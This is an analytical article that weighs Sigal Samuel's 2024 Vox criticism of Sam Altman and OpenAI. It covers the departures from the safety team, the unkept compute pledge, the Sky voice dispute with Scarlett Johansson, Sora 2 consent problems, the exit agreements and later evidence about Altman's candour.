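# Sigal Samuel's critique of Sam Altman's trustworthiness and of ethical AI companies

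## Sigal Samuel's 2024 articles and the departures from OpenAI's safety team

Sigal Samuel is a reporter at the American news site Vox. In 2024 she published several articles arguing that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the public good reason to distrust them. By August she had extended the argument to every big AI company, writing that commercial pressure makes it practically impossible to run one ethically. She included even Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety.

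Samuel's background is more in ethics than in business reporting. She is a senior reporter for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that covers AI, neuroscience, poverty and other problems with an ethical side, and she co-hosts its podcast. She was previously religion editor at the Atlantic. Interfaith America's biography, *Sigal Samuel*, also lists a philosophy degree from McGill, a novel and a children's book about the first female rabbi.

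Samuel's *"I lost trust": Why the OpenAI team in charge of safeguarding humanity imploded*, published on May 17, 2024, is about the safety researchers who were leaving OpenAI. Later that month Samuel (2024) wrote about Sky, a ChatGPT voice that many listeners found similar to Scarlett Johansson's. On August 5 she published *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, which starts from Anthropic's conduct. "I lost trust" also mentions the agreements that OpenAI made departing employees sign, but Samuel's Vox colleague Kelsey Piper, who was reporting on the company in the same weeks, broke that story.

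Samuel's coverage discloses that Vox Media, which owns Vox, has a partnership with OpenAI, and that the foundation of an early Anthropic investor helps fund Future Perfect. The August article uses Anthropic as its leading example of a company that has let people down, which is hard to reconcile with any suspicion that the foundation's money makes Vox gentle with Anthropic and hard on OpenAI.

### OpenAI's structure and the firing of November 2023

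OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The founders worried that humans might lose control of such a system. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they thought a nonprofit would be more trustworthy with the technology than a for-profit company like Google, which then had the leading laboratory.

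The work turned out to need far more money than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a return, up to a fixed cap. The nonprofit stayed on top. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes how this looked by 2023: a charity fully owned the business that sold ChatGPT, and Microsoft had put $10 billion into that business in January. The nonprofit board was meant to put humanity's interests before those of investors, and it could fire the chief executive. (OpenAI has since restructured.)

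On November 17, 2023, the board used that power to remove Altman. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2023), the directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours.

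Altman returned within days of his firing. Most of the staff had sided with him, and the directors had to give way or risk the company collapsing or its employees moving to Microsoft, as the technology news site The Decoder recounts. New directors replaced most of the old ones. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had voted to remove Altman and then publicly regretted it, lost his seat. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) traces the later loss of executives from that point. A law firm later reviewed the firing and found in Altman's favour, but the newsletter Tech Brew notes that the review never produced a written report.

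Whether any of this was about safety is less clear than people on either side tend to assume. The board's statement did not mention safety. A May 2024 commentary in the legal publication Lawfare interpreted the directors' complaint to be that they could not rely on Altman to share information relevant to safety. It also acknowledged that an outsider at the time could have seen the dispute as ordinary corporate politics, in which a board resented a powerful founder. Over the next six months, employees who worked on safety began to leave OpenAI, which gave outsiders more evidence to consider.

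### "I lost trust"

In July 2023 OpenAI had formed a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team and gave themselves four years to do it. In an interview that autumn, Leike estimated that the team had about 20 people.

On Tuesday, May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months into its planned four years. Samuel's article came out that Friday.

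Samuel thought the departures were about people, mainly Altman. Her sources told her that safety-minded employees had stopped believing him. She was disputing a theory then popular on social media, under the slogan "What did Ilya see?", that Sutskever had left because he had come across a frightening breakthrough in the laboratory. She counted at least five departures since November besides those of the two leaders, some voluntary and some not. One insider described "trust collapsing bit by bit", like dominoes. Another spoke of a "loss of belief" that OpenAI meant what it said about its plans and values.

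Both of those sources were anonymous, as were the people who accused Altman of being manipulative and of acting against his own public statements on safety. The Decoder repeats those accusations from Samuel's article. These anonymous accounts can be compared with what the seven people who left had said under their own names by the end of that week.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | How he left | Reason on record |
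|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led the superalignment team | Resigned, May 2024 | A new personal project; he expressed confidence in OpenAI's leaders |
| Jan Leike | Co-led the superalignment team | Resigned, May 2024 | Long disagreement with the leadership over priorities |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Resigned, April 2024 | Lost trust in the leadership |
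| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy and governance | Resigned | Took a research post at the Institute for Law & AI |
| William Saunders | Superalignment team | Resigned, February 2024 | Declined to comment |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment team | OpenAI dismissed him | Alleged leaking |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment team | OpenAI dismissed him | Alleged leaking |

Only Kokotajlo states Samuel's thesis explicitly, and the headline comes from him. He told her that he joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, came to see that it would not, and "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He is a strong witness in one respect, because he refused to sign the company's exit agreement so that he could stay free to criticise it, though he believed this would cost him equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when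 he was hired still prevented him from telling Samuel everything. But even he spoke of "leadership" and did not single out Altman.

Leike didn't either. In a thread on X on the day of Samuel's article, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. This is a serious charge from the person who ran the work, and it supports Samuel's account of unhappy safety staff. But it is a complaint about where the company put its effort, and someone who completely trusted the chief executive's word could still make it.

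The claim that staff had lost faith in Altman personally rests on anonymous sources. Samuel acknowledged this and explained that OpenAI's exit agreements contained a promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Under those conditions, a former employee's silence, or a warm farewell like Sutskever's, is very little evidence of what they thought. The agreements explain why few critics gave their names, but they aren't evidence of what the silent ones would have said.

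Samuel also reported that Altman had alarmed the safety staff, for example by raising money from autocratic governments, including Saudi Arabia's, for a new company to make AI chips. She asked why he was in such a hurry to acquire chips, which would only speed up the technology, if he wanted to build AI in the safest way possible. The software developer Michael Tsai quoted the passage in *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI* (2024) but did not think that wanting access to chips was a bad sign. He did think that the safety staff had clearly lost a power struggle.

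Tsai has a point. Axios describes the strategy OpenAI had openly adopted by then, which was to release AI widely and early so that people could get used to it and expose its flaws. A chief executive who sincerely believed in that strategy would need many chips, and an employee who thought it reckless would have reason to resign but not necessarily to call him a liar. The dispute over the team's own computing power is better evidence for a loss of trust, because OpenAI had promised a specific figure.

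### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, and the safety staff were competing for it with the people who build products.

Four days after Samuel's article, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the team never received anything close to 20%, and instead drew on the company's ordinary budget for computing power, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. These sources were anonymous too, but Leike's public remark about struggling for computing power is consistent with their account.

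The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for a total of 20%, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. The pledge also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI held in July 2023. AI companies were adding computing power very fast, so by 2027 the same amount would have been a small part of the total.

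According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. This fits the loosest reading of the promise, which would allow OpenAI to provide 1% or 2% in the team's first year and most of the rest in its fourth. But that is a weak defence, since OpenAI dissolved the team before its first year was out. OpenAI could argue that the rest went to whichever groups took over the research, but it would need to produce figures for them.

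### How OpenAI answered

Altman's first response to Leike was conciliatory. He thanked Leike on X, wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do", and promised a longer post. That post, co-signed by Brockman, came that Saturday, May 18.

They wrote that OpenAI had made the world more aware of what AGI might bring, and had called for international governance before that was popular. They said it had also laid the groundwork for releasing models safely, for example with GPT-4. It knew the work would get harder, they added, so the year before it had adopted a Preparedness Framework, a set of internal procedures for judging dangerous capabilities. In response to the charge of rushing, they wrote that they were not yet sure when future models would meet OpenAI's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". According to Axios, OpenAI said the superalignment team's work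 was being spread across the company.

In their note, Altman and Brockman did not address Leike's most concrete complaint. They did not mention the 20% or say how much computing power safety research would get from then on. Their statement about delaying releases is the only part an outsider could later hold them to, and it commits them to very little.

Other observers were not sure that Altman was the problem. The Decoder took the support he had received in November as a sign that the company had no widespread trouble with his leadership. That support is weaker evidence than it looks, because Samuel's claim was about a small group of safety staff, and most of a company can back a chief executive whom that group distrusts. The Decoder also suggested that safety research might be weak because competition was pushing OpenAI to put speed first, or because managers increasingly believed that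 AGI was further off than they had thought. The first explanation is close to the view that Samuel herself reached in August. Axios thought the resignations might reflect a deeper split inside OpenAI, but found it at least as likely that they were the last opposition to a strategy that had already won.

### The teams that came afterwards

The departures continued through October. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities in May. By early August he was leaving as well, and Leike had gone to Anthropic, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Later that month Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by his estimate nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned, and OpenAI broke up his team too.

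OpenAI had by then created a seven-person mission alignment team to keep AGI development true to the founding aim of benefiting humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), a strongly critical blog post. Closing a team does not prove that its work has stopped, and a company may have good reasons to spread safety researchers among the groups that build models. Altman described his plans loosely in the New Yorker investigation. In remarks quoted by Tech Brew, he said that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects", and that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety.

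## The ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's

On May 13, 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Speaking in the Sky voice, it bantered and flirted with OpenAI's employees. Many viewers thought of *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week after the demonstration, Johansson revealed that Altman had twice asked her to be a voice of ChatGPT.

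Samuel wrote about the dispute in a Vox newsletter that is much less guarded than her report on the safety staff. Altman had said that Sky's voice "was never intended to resemble" Johansson's, and Samuel called this "at first blush, an absurd claim". Parts of her reasoning hold up well, but the casting records suggest that "absurd" is too strong.

### The timeline and the statements

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a post the company published on May 19 and expanded three days later.

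| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | Casting directors working with OpenAI call for voice actors, and over 400 submissions arrive in under a week |
| June and July 2023 | The five chosen actors, including Sky's, record in San Francisco |
| September 11, 2023 | Altman asks Johansson to take part; she declines a week later through her agent |
| September 25, 2023 | OpenAI releases the five voices in ChatGPT |
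| May 10, 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's team whether she would reconsider |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o, and Altman posts the single word "her" on X |
| May 15, 2024 | OpenAI and Johansson's team begin to discuss her concerns |
| May 19, 2024 | OpenAI withdraws Sky and denies that it imitates Johansson |
| May 20, 2024 | Johansson and Altman each issue a statement |

Johansson's account differs from OpenAI's in some details. She said the second request came two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI's dates put it three days before. She also said Altman wanted to hire her as the voice of the system because she would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about AI. OpenAI says he invited her to be a sixth voice alongside the five it had already recorded.

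Johansson's lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had made Sky, according to her publicist in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). Johansson said OpenAI then "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down. She was angry that Altman would "pursue a voice" so like hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast Sky's actor before anyone contacted Johansson, that it had paused the voice out of respect for her, and that he was sorry "we didn't communicate better".

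### Three different accusations

Samuel distinguished three claims that people conflated in the public debate. The first was that OpenAI built Sky from recordings of Johansson, the second that it used another actor but wanted her to sound like Johansson, and the third that the two women simply sound alike. Samuel allowed that the first could be false and argued mainly for the second.

Samuel's evidence was circumstantial. Altman had named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film, OpenAI had released a chatbot with a similar voice, and he had tweeted the film's title moments later. Johansson then revealed that he had tried to hire her. Samuel concluded that *Her* had probably inspired the voice, and that OpenAI might well have intended the likeness to Johansson.

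She then challenged OpenAI's main defence, that it had cast Sky's actor before contacting Johansson. Even if true, she wrote, this does not show that nobody intended a resemblance, or that OpenAI trained the model only on the hired actor's voice. She put both points to the company and had no reply by the time she published. Her logic is right, since a producer can look for a soundalike before contacting the star.

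The claim that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice is the easiest to test, and the evidence is against it. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) drew on casting documents, recordings, and interviews with casting directors and the agent of the actor who voiced Sky. OpenAI hired the actor in June 2023, about three months before Altman first approached Johansson. The reporters listened to brief recordings of the actor's first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If so, OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings to create the voice.

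A technical comparison supports the same conclusion. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, found no match between the two voices and told IT Brew (*Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*, 2024) that cloning was "very unlikely". He added that no detection system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it trained Sky on. Samuel's second question therefore remains formally open, but nobody has produced evidence of copying.

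### How alike the voices are

*Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports an analysis that a speech laboratory at Arizona State University ran for NPR. The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than those of 98% of the other actresses, which leaves roughly a dozen who were at least as close. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored closer than she did.

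The laboratory also estimated that the vocal tracts (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) that would produce the two voices are the same length. But Sky was slightly higher in pitch and a little less breathy, and it was more expressive than Johansson had been even in *Her*. Visar Berisha, the computer scientist who led the work, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

Johansson and her friends had grounds for hearing a likeness, but some people heard very little. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave and had spent many hours listening to Sky's voice actor, told The Washington Post that Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, though she granted that both were breathy and husky. On OpenAI's user forum, in a thread titled *OpenAI reveals details about ChatGPT voices along with special reference to Sky*, one user said they had never made the connection "before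 I was told to". Jang and the forum's users were hardly neutral, but the remark about being told is worth taking seriously because Sky had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months before the demonstration, and the wider outcry came only after GPT-4o had made the voice livelier and Altman had tweeted the name of the film.

The 98% figure can't show what OpenAI intended. A warm, husky voice will resemble some famous actress's, and listeners made the comparison after hearing Sky. But the strongest point in Samuel's case is that they thought of the actress Altman had tried to hire.

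### Whether OpenAI intended the likeness

The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. The agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actor. Jang told The Washington Post that Murati, as chief technology officer, had made the decisions alone, and that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she'd had to listen to Johansson's voice after people began comparing it with Sky.

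This evidence goes well beyond the order of events that Samuel had been answering, but it has limits. OpenAI supplied the documents. The people who vouched for the process had all worked on it or represented someone who had, and whoever picked the finalists could have favoured a voice like Samantha's without writing it down. NPR noted that it was still unknown whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson to the casting team as an inspiration. OpenAI had also hired a film director to help shape ChatGPT's personality, and a casting flier can't show what that director had in mind.

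The evidence on the other side is about Altman's tastes and his behaviour after the casting. Fortune (2024) dated his remark about his favourite film to September 2023, when Sky's actor had already finished recording. His tweet eight months later shows that he was happy for people to connect the new product with *Her*, a film about talking to a computer, but he could have posted the same word about an assistant with an entirely different voice. Samuel moves rather quickly from a product inspired by the film to a voice meant to resemble its star, and Altman had denied only the second.

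Altman's approaches to Johansson are harder to explain. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, asked in The Washington Post why anyone would contact her two days before the launch if the voice had nothing to do with her. OpenAI says it wanted her as an additional voice. If so, the approach is slight evidence against Samuel's view, because a company that thought it already had a Johansson soundalike would gain little by adding the real Johansson. If Johansson is right that Altman wanted her to voice the whole system, that argument is much weaker. Altman clearly wanted the association with *Her*, but there is little evidence that OpenAI chose Sky's actor to get it.

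### Why OpenAI withdrew the voice

Samuel asked why OpenAI would take Sky down if it had done nothing wrong. But an innocent company could easily have done the same. OpenAI had received two letters from a film star's lawyers in the week of a major launch, and it could drop one of its five voices and lose little.

OpenAI also had legal reasons to worry. In the 1980s Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in its advertisements, and hired an impersonator when she declined. A US appeals court ruled in Midler's favour. OpenAI could have replied that it cast its actor before approaching Johansson and that the actor used her own natural voice. Humphrey expected that a jury would have to decide whether people could identify Sky as Johansson, and he counted Altman's tweet and his two approaches to her against the company. Android Authority (2024) reported that lawyers thought Johansson might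 have a case even after the casting documents came out. A lawsuit would also have let her lawyers demand internal records. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* gives this as one reason AI companies prefer to settle such disputes.

No lawsuit seems to have followed. TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked*, a retrospective from August 2026, ends its account with the two letters and Sky's withdrawal. It also says Altman went ahead with Sky after Johansson declined, but doesn't mention the earlier casting of Sky's voice actor. Without a trial, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to question Altman or the casting team under oath.

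OpenAI's silence about its approaches to Johansson supports Samuel's critique better than its withdrawal of the voice does. When the company first denied any connection, it did not disclose that its chief executive had twice tried to recruit her. The public learned that from Johansson, and OpenAI added the dates to its post two days later. Axios reported that a growing number of critics felt they now understood the old board's complaint that Altman was not consistently candid. Omitting an awkward fact is less serious than lying about the casting, but the documents support the charge of omission.

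### Obliging female voices

Samuel has two ethical objections that apply whether or not OpenAI copied Johansson's voice. One is that companies give their assistants friendly female voices, as Apple did with Siri, Amazon with Alexa and Microsoft with Cortana. Samuel cites research that found people prefer a female voice for help, because they perceive it as non-threatening, and a male voice for authoritative statements. Companies also make their assistants always cheerful, partly because cheerfulness keeps people using them. Samuel worries that millions of people will get used to a woman's voice that exists to serve and flatter them.

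Others made the same complaint. An article in The Conversation placed Sky in a long history of gender stereotyping in technology, and *The voices of AI are telling us a lot* (2024), a New York Times essay reprinted in The Star, argued that developers were copying dated film fantasies of how machines should talk. The research on which voices people prefer explains why companies choose these ones, but it can't show whether the voices change how people treat actual women.

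OpenAI's best reply is that it offered five voices and let users choose. It had also set some limits on the persona. If a user asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, Jang wanted it to turn them down gently, and the director came up with a line in which it offered to be "a cheerleader, not a participant". Murati's defence of the flirting was weaker. She told NPR that the behaviour was "not preset" and that the model reacts to whoever is talking to it. But a day later Google showed its own assistant, Project Astra, which also had a female voice and was much more matter-of-fact, so developers could evidently avoid flirtation. The objection is therefore partly justified as a criticism of OpenAI's design, but female voices were common throughout the industry, so OpenAI's choice of one is weak evidence about Altman in particular.

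### A woman's refusal

The other objection is about consent. Samuel wrote that Johansson said no, but that Altman used a voice like hers anyway and then said publicly that she was wrong about his intentions.

The strongest answer is that Johansson could refuse the use of her own voice but had no right to decide whether another actor could use hers. In a statement to The Washington Post, the actor who voiced Sky wrote that the backlash sometimes "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that nobody who knew her well had ever compared her to Johansson. OpenAI had promised to pay its actors for as long as its products used their voices, so the withdrawal of Sky may also have cost her money.

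If OpenAI did not set out to imitate Johansson, most of the objection fails, because Altman asked her, accepted her answer and released a voice he already had. The objection to his tweet still stands. Altman knew that Johansson had declined to voice ChatGPT, and she had not yet answered his second request, when he promoted the product by tweeting the title of the film in which she had played an AI. The tweet publicly linked her to ChatGPT, regardless of whose voice it used.

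### Sora 2 and other people's likenesses

OpenAI faced the question of consent again on September 30, 2025, when it released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Users could upload "cameos", videos of themselves and their friends, and the system would put those people into new scenes (Barkin, 2025, *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*). Owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out to keep them from appearing, but living people had to opt in before their voices and likenesses could be used.

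The opt-in rule did not work reliably. During the invite-only launch, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and he complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the union says OpenAI apologised. In an October 20 joint statement with Cranston and the talent agencies, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for what the parties called "unintentional generations".

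Families of the dead also had to object. NPR's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that users had made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. altered his "I Have a Dream" speech, and that Robin Williams's daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending her videos of her father. Gutierrez (2025) reported that OpenAI blocked new videos of King only after his daughter Bernice called the existing ones "demeaning, disjointed". In a post reproduced by Cartoon Brew, Altman promised rightsholders more control over copyrighted characters, similar to the opt-in rule for likenesses.

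As in the Sky dispute, OpenAI released the product first and dealt with consent after someone prominent complained, which does little to help people without an agent or a union. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. But OpenAI's conduct had also improved. It had a consent rule for living people from the start, admitted that the rule had failed, and joined the union in backing the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas. Johansson had called for such legislation in 2024. OpenAI could also concede the facts more easily this time, since users had made the videos and nobody could dispute whom they showed.

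OpenAI shut Sora down before there was much time to see whether the stronger safeguards worked. It announced the decision in March 2026 (AP, 2026) and closed the app on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

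## OpenAI's exit agreements and the evidence on Altman's candour

Samuel's article about OpenAI's safety staff relied heavily on anonymous sources, mainly because of an agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. Her Vox colleague Kelsey Piper (2024) described the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published the same day as Samuel's article, May 17, 2024. The agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

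Samuel used the agreements to explain why so few critics gave their names. The agreements soon became evidence about Altman too, because he said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Piper obtained papers with his signature on them.

### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's employees often received most of their pay as company units that vested over time. Because the company was private, they couldn't sell these units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises for current and former staff.

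Piper's second report, which Vox published on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. These were the ones that gave OpenAI its hold over people who left:

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Gave leavers 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) or lose their vested units |
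| Agreement with the ban on criticism | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Offered leavers nothing in return except the vested equity they already had |
| Incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity | Sam Altman, on April 10, 2023 | Cancelled vested equity after 60 days without a release, and let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's equity to zero or decide who could sell |

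Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI on March 1 with vested equity worth $1.7 million and $300,000 in other savings. If she hasn't signed the exit agreement by April 30, OpenAI can cancel the equity, and her wealth falls from $2 million to $300,000. If she signs, she keeps the equity but can never criticise the company. She could still lose any equity she hasn't sold if she gives a critical interview five years later. OpenAI could also let her keep the equity but bar her from tender offers, which would leave her with $1.7 million on paper and no practical way to spend it while OpenAI stayed private.

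Departing employees often had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to read them, but a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and adding that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Most people signed. When one man declined and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers.

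Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". VentureBeat pointed out that other technology companies use some of the same kinds of agreement, and it is not very shocking for a company to buy a departing employee's silence with money it does not owe. OpenAI seems to have tried that with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed for alleged leaking. By his own account, summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he was about to earn equity worth close to a million dollars when the company fired him, and it offered him the equity if he signed. He refused. The standard agreement was worse because it offered departing employees only the vested equity they already had.

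Kokotajlo also refused, though the equity made up most of his family's wealth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical. When he refused, he expected to lose the equity after 60 days, but if OpenAI's later assurances are accurate, he did not lose it.

### Altman's signature

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

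Altman went further on X the next day, May 18, acknowledging that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said it should never have been there and admitted the episode embarrassed him. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" but ought to have known. Four days later Piper reported that the incorporation documents, which OpenAI had cited as its authority for the threats, had three signatures on the last page, all Altman's.

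Altman's signature proves that he formally approved rules for cancelling vested equity 13 months before he said he had been unaware of the problem. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know", but the signature alone can't establish that. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and Altman may not have read the rules. He also may not have known how his staff were using the clauses, with seven-day deadlines and emails about equity.

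His sentence is also ambiguous. If "this" meant the pressure on departing employees, the incorporation documents do not contradict him. If it meant the power to cancel vested equity, he had signed that power into effect himself, and he had forgotten it, had never read it or was not telling the truth. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem, but he did not explain how the clauses got there.

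Kwon had given employees a fuller account in an internal message that leaked to Piper. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team did catch this" about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. His account is specific, and it is plausible that a clause from 2019 survived because nobody senior thought about it. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day rule in one plain sentence. And if the team noticed the problem in April, OpenAI told former employees nothing about it until a reporter published the terms. At most, the documents establish that Altman was seriously careless about a contract that gave his company power over its critics. They make his claim of ignorance harder to believe but don't disprove it.

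OpenAI announced that it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also said it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who had refused to sign, and no former employee is known to have lost any. Samuel had written that people who refuse to sign "give up" their equity, which is what OpenAI threatened but not what happened.

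Piper thought the announcement was a big step forward, but noted that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics sell. A spokesperson told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. Thezvi objected that OpenAI had said it did not intend to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them.

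### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, after OpenAI had apologised for its exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for lasting protections for workers who warn about AI's risks. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

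The signatories wanted companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture in which staff could speak publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that staff should use a proper internal process first, once one existed.

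OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. In the statement, she neither accepted nor rejected any of the four requests.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made a substantive objection to the letter. He thought it would let safety staff decide for themselves when to disclose secrets, and that disclosing a leading laboratory's confidential information could itself be dangerous. He also said AI companies had always let employees voice fears of catastrophe in public as long as they kept secrets, and that the letter put this trust at risk. Thezvi, who was otherwise sympathetic to the signatories, agreed that the request about confidential information was "asking a lot". But Achiam's objection doesn't address the letter's other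 requests. His description of an open culture also fits current employees much better than former ones, since until a few weeks earlier OpenAI had been asking people who left to stay silent for life.

The headline of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points to a limit of the letter, which does not describe any dangerous incidents. Neel Nanda, a signatory who worked at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic, said he had nothing to warn about at either company and had signed partly to show that the demand was not only about OpenAI. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted protection, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Altman is honest.

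### Helen Toner and the New Yorker investigation

Critics who think Altman is untrustworthy cite more than the exit agreement. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. According to VentureBeat, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, said on the TED AI Show in late May 2024 that he had not told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both spoke on the record about events they had witnessed. But Toner had an interest in justifying the firing, and Altman may have agreed with Kokotajlo and later changed his mind.

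In April 2026 the New Yorker published a much larger investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They worked on it for about 18 months, interviewed more than a hundred people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They also obtained internal documents, including the memos that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had compiled for the board before it fired Altman. Tech Brew reports that one memo opens by listing behaviour in which Sutskever thought Altman showed "a consistent pattern", and that the first item is "Lying".

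The reporters also had more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei had wanted OpenAI to commit to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. According to his notes, he found out as OpenAI closed its 2019 deal with Microsoft that Microsoft had received a veto over OpenAI merging with such a rival. He wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

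Both men later started their own AI companies, so they have commercial reasons to think badly of Altman, but they wrote these documents while they still worked for OpenAI. The documents show that two of its most senior people distrusted Altman well before Samuel wrote about the subject, which gives her anonymous sources some support. The documents can't show that every accusation in them is correct.

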